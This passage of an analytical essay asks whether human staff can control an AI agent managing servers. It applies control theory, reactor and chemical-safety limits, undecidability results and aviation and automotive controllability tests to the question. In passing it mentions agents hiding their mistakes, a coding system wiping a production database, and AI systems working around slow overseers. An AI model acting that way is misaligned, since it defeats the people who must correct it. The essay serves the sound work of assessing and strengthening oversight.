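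Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that repairs run at full speed from the first second, that nobody repairs the wrong machine, and that a repaired server does not immediately copy the fault again. It also assumes that there is only one fault. A controller that must keep an unstable system steady all day, against a stream of disturbances, needs much more margin than one that must recover from a single fault.

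Skogestad (1996), in *A Procedure for SISO Controllability Analysis*, gives two rules for the controller's bandwidth in continuous control of this kind. Bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency of disturbance that the controller can counteract. To stabilise a system that grows at rate p, the bandwidth must exceed about 2p. With a delay d in the loop, it must stay below about 1/d. Both can hold only if pd is less than 0.5. Skogestad concludes that if such requirements conflict, the system is not controllable and only a redesign can fix it.

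For the server agent, pd < 0.5 requires a delay of less than 43 seconds, but the actual delay is more than six times that. The staff can therefore rescue the company from an isolated fault but could not tightly control a steady stream of them. The factor e^(pd) also appears in the theory of continuous control. Skogestad and Postlethwaite, who warn that "the system may go unstable before we have time to react", prove that any stabilising controller must, at some frequency, magnify changes in the target or errors in the measurements by at least that factor.

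They also simulate an unstable system whose controller has a capped input. The system recovers from a sudden disturbance of size 0.48, but one of size 0.5 sends it out of control. An assessor who tested only the smaller disturbance would have seen nothing wrong.

### The X-29 and Bode's integral

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted a modest instability at supersonic speeds to make the aircraft more efficient, but the instability became severe at subsonic speeds. If the nose rose slightly, the extra lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity and pushed the nose up further. In some conditions p was 6 per second, so a deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. Stein was an engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the aircraft's control hardware.

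Computers could react quickly enough, but several design teams failed to find a controller that met the military standard. Stein shows that they could have predicted this from a formula due to Hendrik Bode. Let S(ω) be the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. For any controller that stabilises the system, under mild conditions that real hardware meets,

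∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the unstable growth rates)

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system the deterioration has to exceed the improvement. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never gets rid of any.

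In theory, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over very high frequencies that it did no harm. Real machines do not allow this, because parts bend, motors lag and computers take samples only so often. Above a certain frequency, the available bandwidth, nobody can rely on the machine to respond as designed. Stein put this at 40 radians per second for the X-29 and wanted good control up to 3. Suppose that S rises steadily to a peak M at 3, stays there until 40, and is 1 beyond that. The integral then reduces to

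40 ln M = 6π + 3

which gives M ≈ 1.73. Even the best controller of this form would make some disturbances about 73% worse. Stein's corresponding design had a phase margin of 35°, compared with the 45° that the standard required. (The phase margin measures how much additional lag the control loop can take before it becomes unstable.) The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, so failing to meet a safety margin did not make it uncontrollable.

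A recent NASA study suggests that the limit does not depend entirely on the machine. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rebuilt models of the X-29 and confirmed both the integral and the figure of 40. Grauer found that the figure came mainly from the interaction between the control law and the actuators, which move the control surfaces, whereas Stein had attributed it to the airframe and the computers. Better compensation in the control law had raised it from about 25. Bode's integral applies to every controller, but a good one may widen the range of frequencies over which the designer can spread the unavoidable increase in sensitivity.

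Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and found that estimates based on hardware alone were too optimistic. The method gave useful insight but was too imprecise for design. It is probably most useful to a certifier early on, for checking whether a proposed machine is near its limits. According to Stein, the X-29 teams discovered only at the last moment how close their aircraft was to its limits.

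The limit on correction also matters. The JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing in 1989 because of an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces could not move as fast as the control law required. The makers redesigned the control law, but a second aircraft crashed for similar reasons in 1993. They then redesigned it again, this time successfully.

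### Why a reactor gives its operators time

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is larger than the last by a fraction δ, and a generation lasts l seconds on average, power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every

T = l/δ seconds

Engineers call T the reactor period. In the simple limit, it corresponds to 1/p. Most neutrons appear almost at once when an atom splits, and a typical generation of these prompt neutrons lasts about 0.0001 seconds. With δ = 0.001, T would be a tenth of a second. According to BYU's lecture *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, power would then grow by a factor of 22,027 in one second.

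Reactors are manageable because a few neutrons arrive late. For uranium-235, *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for reactor staff, gives their share as 0.65%. Fragments of the split atoms emit them after an average of about 12.8 seconds. The average generation time is therefore

l = 0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8 ≈ 0.083 seconds

and T becomes 83 seconds. In one second, power now rises by 1.2%. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred makes the growth about 800 times slower, and neither the operators nor the control rods have to be any faster.

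This protection ends once δ exceeds the share of delayed neutrons, because the reactor no longer needs them to sustain its growth. In an example on an International Atomic Energy Agency training page, δ is 0.012 and the generation time is 60 millionths of a second. The period is then 0.005 seconds, far too short for any operator to react. An assessor who had measured the period only in normal operation would not have foreseen this.

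Designers can also build the reactor so that the chain reaction slows its own growth. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criterion 11 requires that, in the power operating range, the reactor's prompt inherent feedback tend to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity. Hotter uranium fuel, for example, absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction before any instrument registers a change. The reactor must meet this requirement however good its control system is.

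At low power the Chernobyl reactor did the opposite. As water in its tubes turned to steam, the reaction grew stronger and made more steam. Stein estimates that in the final seconds of the 1986 accident power was growing at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, and that the automatic controller was inserting all the control rods available to it at full speed. Stein's explanation, "too little control authority, applied too slowly", amounts to a U that was too small and a d that was too long. (Later investigators found that the rods' graphite tips also increased the reaction at first, which the simple limit does not cover.)

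### When the cooling fails

Chemical engineers use the same reasoning in a routine test. Many industrial reactions give off heat, which speeds them up, and cooling keeps the temperature level. In the test, engineers assume that the cooling has failed and estimate how much time the staff would have to respond. Francis Stoessel, a Swiss process-safety specialist, developed the test into a widely used scheme.

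The assessor first works out how hot the mixture could get if the intended reaction ran to completion without cooling. At that temperature a second reaction may begin, in which the mixture decomposes. The time to maximum rate is the time from there until the decomposition is at its fastest, assuming that no heat escapes. A common approximation is

TMR = cRT²/(qE)

where c is the mixture's specific heat, R the gas constant, T the starting temperature in kelvins, q the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, and E the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. In Stoessel's scheme, a time of more than 24 hours means that a runaway is unlikely, because staff have time to restore the cooling or take other measures. Less than 8 hours, about one working shift, means that it is likely.

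For an invented mixture with c = 2,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin, E = 100,000 joules per mole, and a heat output of 1 watt per kilogram at 400 kelvins (127°C), the formula gives about 7.4 hours, which puts the process in the worst class. If the mixture could reach only 380 kelvins, its heat output would be about a fifth as high and the time would be over 32 hours, which would put the process in the best class. The designers might achieve this 20-degree reduction by adding an ingredient more slowly.

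Stoessel's scheme rates the severity of a runaway separately, by how far the temperature would rise, so a process that leaves plenty of time for correction could still destroy the building. The scheme is practical because a laboratory can measure q and E on a small sample in a calorimeter and work out how long a runaway would take without letting a full-sized reactor run away.

### Time budgets for AI agents

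AI agents have no equivalent of this test, although some of the quantities it would need are easy to measure, such as an agent's rate of action, which is recorded in its logs. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which the attackers had used its Claude model as an agent. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it did so. The attackers were misusing the agent deliberately and it had not escaped their control, but the case gives an idea of how much faster an agent can act than people can investigate.

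However, the rate of action is a poor substitute for p. The server agent does 500 tasks a day, or about one every 3 minutes, which seems slow enough for people to follow. It starts only one or two tasks in the 4.5 minutes before repairs begin, but the danger comes from the servers copying the fault from one another, which continues whatever the agent does next. Another agent could make a hundred changes a second to an unpublished draft and still leave its supervisors all the time they need.

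A company can run a drill to measure its time to act and its repair capacity. Staff give the stop command and time how long it takes for every process to end, then restore a set of servers and count how many they finish per minute. An assessor can measure the time to notice by planting harmless faults and timing how long staff take to spot them. This is harder to do well, because staff who expect a drill watch more closely and an agent may hide its own mistakes.

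The assessor also needs to know how long staff take to notice a fault when they are slowest, including on nights and holidays, not just their average time. If stopping the server agent takes 30 seconds, its staff must notice a fault within 4 minutes 21 seconds. If their times were normally distributed with a mean of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute, they would miss that deadline for more than a third of faults.

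No agreed measure exists for how fast an agent's errors spread. The rate depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent, so a figure for one company's network may be useless for another's. An agent can save a false belief in its memory and act on it in every later task, or pass it to other agents that do the same. Some damage has no period of growth. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a production database before any correction could begin. For leaked customer data, U is zero. In such cases the time budget is the time before the action, and only a limit that is already in place can help.

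Engineers already rely on such limits for machines that are too fast for people to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, whose designers define the permitted behaviour in advance and enforce it automatically. This works because the designers can describe every relevant situation formally. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls to limit an AI system's failures becomes impossible when its context changes or the scope of its actions is unlimited. They do not quantify how fast is too fast for human supervision, but the simple limit can be used to calculate this if p is known.

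For errors that do spread gradually, a certifier could borrow the chemists' method. In an isolated copy of the company's network, the tester would plant a harmless marker in one server's settings, count the affected servers every few seconds, and calculate p from the early growth. The measurement would have to be precise, because if the server agent's fault doubled every 55 seconds instead of every 60, the limit would fall to about 26 servers, and one fault would have become 30 by the time repairs began. A tester who knew the doubling time only to the nearest 10 seconds would have to return the verdict "not shown controllable".

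## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Some computer scientists argue that a theorem already shows that at least very capable AI cannot be controlled, which would make all this measuring unnecessary. They usually start from Alan Turing's theorem about whether programs ever finish.

### From halting to harm

Some programs halt and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, which will happen. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts that it will halt and halts if the procedure predicts that it will loop. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

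Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried the result over from halting to harm. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on input D would harm people. A second procedure, Control, blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The proof that Harm cannot exist has four steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
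2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T halts, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program a computer can run, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem for every case.

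*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. A short program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. It would pass any practical test, because no counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

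Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the difficulty to almost every question a certifier might ask about a program's behaviour. If a yes-or-no question about what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for all of them. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is built. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. A technician can likewise check whether the server agent's configuration contains the password to the backups, but whether the agent will ever use that password to delete them is the kind of question the theorem covers.

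### Why the theorem does not settle the verdict

The proof is sound, but it applies to a procedure that must be right about every program. It does not rule out a correct answer about a particular program. For example, a program without loops obviously halts. The proof also does not show that any program is dangerous, and HaltHarm itself is harmless if T runs forever.

The theorem also concerns a procedure that must give a correct yes or no in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it otherwise*. Without the second condition, a strategy could succeed by blocking everything. A certifier has more freedom because it can answer "not shown controllable", so it can reject the Goldbach program without knowing whether it is safe.

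The drawback is that some harmless programs never get approval, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any sound set of rules. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify it, because it would then take that action, so it finds no certificate and remains safe. Pérez-Acle concludes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, and should not try to judge every program.

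Control also requires less than prediction. A bank's computer can refuse every payment above a limit without knowing whether a customer will ever attempt one. In Pérez-Acle's terms, watching a program eventually reveals any forbidden action it takes, but never proves that it won't take one. This matters little if a device can block the action when the program attempts it, but it is a serious problem if the harm is done before anybody can recognise it.

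Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious than their title. They accept that approximate solutions may exist, and say that at best the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful could be made arbitrarily small but not zero. A certifier who works with an agreed limit on the probability of unacceptable outcomes could accept such an error rate.

### Machines built to halt

The fullest published reply is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but stress that it is about an *arbitrary* AI. Engineers can instead start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all with the same proven properties.

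Their main example is halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. Alternatively, a filter could inspect each output during use and replace any it rejects with a harmless one.

An agent lacks this guarantee because it runs the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues restore it with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intended, but they state that it does not make the system aligned.

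For the server agent, it would not even end the danger, because a fault would keep spreading from server to server. A proof about the program does not establish whether the deployment can be controlled.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted designs. They argue that a superintelligence needs the whole state of the world as input to help with epidemics or climate change, and that available methods of formal verification cannot handle that input. This may be true of such a machine, but it is not a reason against restricting an agent that only has to manage 200 servers.

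### Answerable in theory

A question can be decidable but take too long to answer in practice. A message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible messages, far too many to check. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to complete them.

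Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about whether a program will misbehave must sometimes take about as long as running the program. If programs may run for at most T steps, a checker can find out whether one misbehaves by running it for T steps. But if a checker always answered well before that limit, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related result by Yao for settings in which checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. In such problems, a single counterexample is quick to verify, but nobody knows a fast general way to show that there are none.

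These proofs are worst-case results. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". This is only mildly reassuring about AI agents, because an agent trained to get its code past a checker does not write programs at random.

A check that takes as long as the program itself may also be practical. If each of the server agent's 500 daily tasks is a script that takes a minute, testing every script first in an isolated copy of the network adds 500 minutes of computing a day. Unlike the theorem's programs, the agent's scripts don't have fixed inputs, so what the test proves depends on how closely the copy matches the real servers.

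### Yampolskiy's case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the same theorems within a broader argument. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and points out that nobody has formally established that they can. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "stop the car":

- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
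- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out why the passenger probably wants to stop, and finds a rest area.
- Under *delegated* control, it does not wait for an order but stops where it calculates that stopping would be good for the passenger.

The passenger has less control at each step. A car that obeys literally is dangerous, and one that always follows its own judgment of what is best for the passenger is no longer under the passenger's control. Yampolskiy argues that no point on this scale offers both complete safety and complete control.

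The distinction is useful for testing. An explicit stop might leave one of the server agent's machines half configured, whereas an implicit stop would let the agent finish or undo the current change first. A developer who claims that the agent "stops on command" should specify which kind of stop they mean. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same scheme to define loss of control. Its definition includes failures of implicit control and of aligned control, which it calls intention-based control.

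Yampolskiy also offers a paradox about explicit control. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" cannot comply without disobeying, so no system can obey every order. This is correct, but a well-trained soldier could not obey that order either, and the paradox has no bearing on whether the server agent stops when staff tell it to. Yampolskiy's later survey of impossibility results, written with Mario Brcic, gives a better definition of control. As reported in Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, A controls B if A can influence B "to achieve A's desired subset of state space". This definition requires a set of acceptable states, not obedience to every order.

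Other impossibility claims also depend on a demanding standard. Haider argues from five theoretical limits that complete control is unattainable, and defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. An aircraft with a human pilot would not meet this standard, because it is not fully predictable. Ellen's research programme looks for limits on keeping artificial general intelligence safe in the long term, which in practice means over a thousand years. A company that wants to run the server agent until its next audit needs a much weaker guarantee.

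Yampolskiy accepts that narrow AI can be made safe, but rejects the reply that engineers need not face an arbitrary AI. His position has some merit, because developers train large models rather than writing them line by line, so nobody specifies the resulting program's behaviour in detail. The server agent is hard to classify as narrow or arbitrary, because its model may be general while its permissions are narrow. Melo and colleagues would presumably answer that developers ought to build models differently, but that does little to help a certifier who has to judge existing models.

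Yampolskiy's argument ultimately rests on placing the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to release something dangerous, but a developer's failure to meet the burden means only that the system has not been shown to be controllable.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also appeals to a law that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Roughly, a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances. Let D be the number of possible disturbances and R the number of responses, and assume that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A given outcome can then arise at most once for each response, so at most R disturbances can end in it. It follows that

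number of different outcomes ≥ D/R

Suppose the server agent can cause six faults, each needing a different repair, and the staff know only two repairs. Depending on the fault, the servers will end up in one of at least three conditions, only one of which is correct. The staff would need six repairs to reach the correct condition every time.

The company can also reduce the number of repairs its staff need. If it withdraws the permissions that make four of the six faults possible, two repairs are enough. Restoring a backup may undo all six faults, in which case the staff need only one response. A controller needs only as many responses as there are situations that require different treatment, which may be far fewer than the things the agent can do. A simple controller can therefore manage a complicated system if it has a response that works in many situations.

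*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to companies that run many agents. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies with their number, tools and autonomy while a person's capacity stays fixed. An agent with ten commands can indeed carry out a million different six-step tasks, but the conclusion follows only if the behaviour that requires separate treatment multiplies as well. The paper's remedy, taken from the management theorist Stafford Beer, is to reduce the agents' variety and amplify the overseers', for instance with software that passes on only the exceptions. Withdrawing six of the ten commands cuts the million possible six-step tasks to 4,096. The paper sensibly adds that the overseers' capacity must suffice at the busiest moment, not just on average.

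*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law more cautiously, to argue that a single audit cannot be the only check on agents that keep producing new behaviour. It calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) is more recent and relies less on theorems. Aguirre argues that meaningful human control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable, and defines such control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

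The central analogy involves a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company. During what feels to the executive like an eight-hour day, the employees work 400 hours, or ten ordinary weeks. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the company in the analogy ends up working around the executive.

If the employees are disloyal, the executive faces opponents who can plan and act fifty times faster. But even loyal employees have to compress ten weeks of work into a summary, and the executive can do little more than approve what they propose. The executive could insist on approving every important step, but the company would then lose to rivals that did not wait. Aguirre argues that the race to build advanced AI creates the same pressure to delegate. Restricting an AI's permissions, as is usually advised, may work, but competition will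 push companies to loosen the restrictions.

If the server agent's fault spread fifty times faster and nothing else changed, the number of faulty servers from which the staff could recover would fall from about 29 to less than one, so even a repair team that started instantly would fail.

The best reply is that people can control a system without following everything it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can reduce the burden on supervisors, provided these still constrain the system when conditions change. The slow executive could have the bank refuse any large payment without a signature, so that however fast the employees worked, the money would not move until the executive had read the request. The reply is weaker if the employees are clever enough to find another way to get the money, and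 nobody could list in advance all the ways a superintelligence might find.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* concedes that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and given new capabilities gradually, might in theory remain under control, but argues that this would require developers to reverse most of their present priorities. The claim about competition is therefore a forecast of what companies will do, not a claim about what is possible. A certifier with the power to refuse release could change how companies behave, because a company would gain nothing by loosening restrictions if it lost its certificate as a result.

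### Which verdicts these arguments would justify

The halting argument lets a certifier reject, without further study, a company's claim that its tool correctly sorts every possible agent into safe and unsafe. The certifier cannot use the argument to show that any particular agent is unsafe.

An evaluator can use Ashby's law to show that a particular deployment is uncontrollable, but only after listing the faults and the responses and finding a fault that no combination of responses corrects. The evaluator can also use the argument from speed, after measuring how fast errors spread and how quickly the controllers can repair them. In both cases, most of the work is collecting this information about the deployment.

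Yampolskiy's case and the rest of Aguirre's justify demanding evidence from developers, and the demand should be greater for some systems than for others. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) is most concerned about systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and a certifier could reasonably ask for more evidence as a system gains each of these. A verdict of "shown uncontrollable" on superintelligence as a class would require a proof covering every design and every set of permissions, including the formally verified systems that *Control Inversion* excepts.

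## Whether people can take control

A stop command that works in 30 seconds is of little use if the person on duty doesn't realise when to give it. An assessor therefore also has to test the people a deployment relies on. Aviation and the car industry have done this for decades by putting an ordinary operator in a realistic situation, introducing a fault, and seeing whether the operator keeps control.

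### The test pilot's three questions

Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on a scale that Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, drew up for NASA. The pilot flies a defined task, such as a landing approach, and then answers up to three questions:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
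2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

At 7 the pilot can't fly precisely enough but is in no danger of losing control. Keeping control takes considerable effort at 8 and intense effort at 9. A rating of 10 means that "control will be lost during some portion of required operation", so a single phase of flight is enough to earn it, just as a single hopeless situation makes a deployment uncontrollable. (Cooper's original scale labelled its tenth grade "Unprintable" and warned of motions violent enough to prevent the pilot's escape.)

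Cooper and Harper describe a fighter that the pilot can control only by giving it complete attention and avoiding some manoeuvres. The aircraft still responds to the stick, but the pilot should answer "no" to the first question if the mission requires those manoeuvres or any other work at the same time. By this standard, the server agent's staff are not in control of it if they can catch its faults only by watching the display all day and their job also includes answering the phone.

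Cooper and Harper also explain why engineers can't judge an aircraft only by measuring how well the pilot flies. Pilots adapt by working harder, so they can fly a bad aircraft almost as precisely as a good one. The difference shows only when something else needs their attention, and test flights often leave out the distractions and stress that would reveal it. An assessor who counted only the faults that supervisors caught could likewise miss that the supervisors were close to their limit.

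The ratings have weaknesses too. One airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 for the landing approach, which means tolerable on this scale, but later said his airline wouldn't accept anything worse than 4½. The numbers also give only an order. Nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, so an average rating can mislead.

### Ordinary skill, alertness and strength

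An airliner has to be controllable by airline pilots, not just test pilots. The US rule for transport aircraft, section 25.143 of the federal aviation regulations, requires them to be safely controllable during take-off, climb, level flight, descent and landing. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, the pilot must be able to change smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even if an engine suddenly fails. The rule for light-sport aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 22.105* (2025), uses the same phrase.

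For strength, the rule sets maximum forces on conventional wheel controls and pedals, in pounds:

| Use of the control | Pitch | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two hands | 75 | 50 | – |
| Short, one hand | 50 | 25 | – |
| Short, pedals | – | – | 150 |
| Prolonged | 10 | 5 | 20 |

A pilot may have to pull on the controls with 75 pounds of force (about 34 kilograms) for a moment, but with no more than 10 pounds for long. A similar distinction probably makes sense for attention. Most people can watch a display closely for five minutes, but that doesn't show they can do it for eight hours.

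The rule gives no figures for skill or alertness, but section 25.149 comes close to measuring them for one emergency. It defines the minimum control speed as the speed at which, after the most critical engine suddenly stops, a pilot can still keep control and fly straight while banking no more than 5 degrees. During the recovery, the pilot must be able to keep the heading from changing by more than 20 degrees without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If the engine fails during the take-off run, the aircraft may drift at most 30 feet sideways. The tester therefore knows in advance which fault to introduce, how suddenly to introduce it, and how large a deviation counts as failure. A test of people who supervise an AI agent needs to specify the same three things.

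### How many drivers would cope

Car makers must allow for a much wider range of operators. In ISO 26262, its safety standard for cars' electrical and electronic systems, ISO (2018) asks them to imagine each malfunction in each relevant driving situation and estimate how many drivers, or other people involved, could avoid the harm.

| Class | Description | Share who can avoid harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
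| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | More than 99% | The steering jams while the car pulls away, and the driver brakes |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | The engine cuts out in a fast bend, and the driver holds the line |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | The brakes fail, and the driver steers around obstacles |

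The maker also rates the severity of the possible injuries from S0 to S3, and how often drivers are in that situation from E0 to E4. A table then converts the three classes into a safety level from A, the least demanding, to D. If any class is zero, no level is required. Otherwise, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. A malfunction that could kill (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) gets level B if the driver's response is in class C1, level C if it is in C2 and level D if it is in C3.

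A maker who can count on the driver has less engineering to do, and so may be tempted to overrate drivers. To counter this, ISO requires the maker to choose the higher class if there is reasonable doubt, and asks for no evidence to support C3, the highest class. A maker who has shown nothing about drivers ends up in the same class as one whose car is known to be uncontrollable. The result is stricter engineering rather than a ban, because a more reliable system is less likely to need the driver to rescue it.

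The standard assumes a driver who is licensed, not tired and obeys the law, although the maker must allow for foreseeable bad habits such as following too closely. It gives less guidance on evidence. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the motor manufacturer Protean Electric, considers controllability the critical factor in setting the safety level and says it is unclear how a maker should justify the class it chooses.

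### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The best-known evidence is a test from the European Code of Practice for driver assistance systems. Three research projects called RESPONSE produced the Code between 1998 and 2008, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicles, argues that the European Code is right to give controllability great weight, because the safety argument for such systems usually relies ultimately on the driver being able to overrule a malfunctioning system.

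In the test, ordinary drivers face a malfunction in a set scenario without being warned, and each passes or fails. If 20 out of 20 pass, ISO accepts the result as adequate evidence for C2.

The arithmetic is less generous. Suppose that a share p of all drivers could cope. The chance that n drivers picked at random all cope is pⁿ. To find what a clean run supports at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

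p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drivers this gives 0.861, so the test supports a claim of about 86%, which ISO states as 85%. C2 starts at 90%.

| Drivers, all successful | Share supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the maker wants to be able to tolerate one failure, the 90% claim needs 46 drivers instead of 29.

ISO's leniency has some justification, because a stricter test would reject more cars that belong in the class. If 95% of drivers could handle a malfunction, which is comfortably within C2, a test with 20 drivers would still produce at least one failure 64% of the time, and a test with 29 would do so 77% of the time. However, a malfunction that only 86% of drivers can handle would pass the 20-driver test about one time in twenty, and a maker could raise its chance of passing by quietly repeating failed tests. The certifier should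 therefore ask for the results of every attempt, not just the successful one.

C1 is the strongest claim about drivers, but it can have the least statistical support, because ISO concedes that a test may need too many people to be feasible and allows expert judgement instead.

### When the car hands back control

The driver in these tests is already driving, but in a car that drives itself part of the time, the driver may be reading when they need to take over. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the regulation at first allowed this only up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and later up to 130 km/h with lane changes.

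When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. The car has to keep driving safely during those ten seconds, in which it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a motorway simulator and prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The typical driver took between four and five seconds after monitoring the car and about six after reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. People would presumably hurry more in an emergency, but a designer who planned for the typical driver would not give the slowest drivers enough time. The regulation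 provides for them by having the car stop itself.

Those drivers also had the advantage of an alert from the car when they needed to act. The server agent sends no alert when it installs a faulty setting, so its staff have to discover the problem themselves, which takes 4 of the 4.5 minutes before they start repairs.

### A test for the server agent's supervisors

Suppose the company claims that its staff can recover from a spreading fault. Under the simple limit worked out earlier, they have 4 minutes 51 seconds to start repairs after the first server becomes faulty. A test modeled on the one for drivers could run as follows.

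The tester picks supervisors from the actual rota, including the night shift and the newest recruit, and excludes the engineers who built the agent. During an ordinary shift, the tester switches the supervisor's display from the real servers to an isolated copy, on which the agent appears to be working normally. Somebody else watches the real servers. The supervisor carries on with the usual phone calls and repairs, and at a random moment the tester plants a fault. The supervisor passes only by intervening correctly before the time is up.

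The company has to write down in advance what the right intervention is. ISO has a similar requirement for cars. If the safety case relies on the driver doing something, the maker must specify the action and the controls available for it. ISO also suggests checking for overload, panic and confusion about which mode the car is in. For the server agent, pressing stop isn't enough, because the servers go on copying the fault from one another, so a supervisor who stopped the agent after one minute and then waited for instructions would fail.

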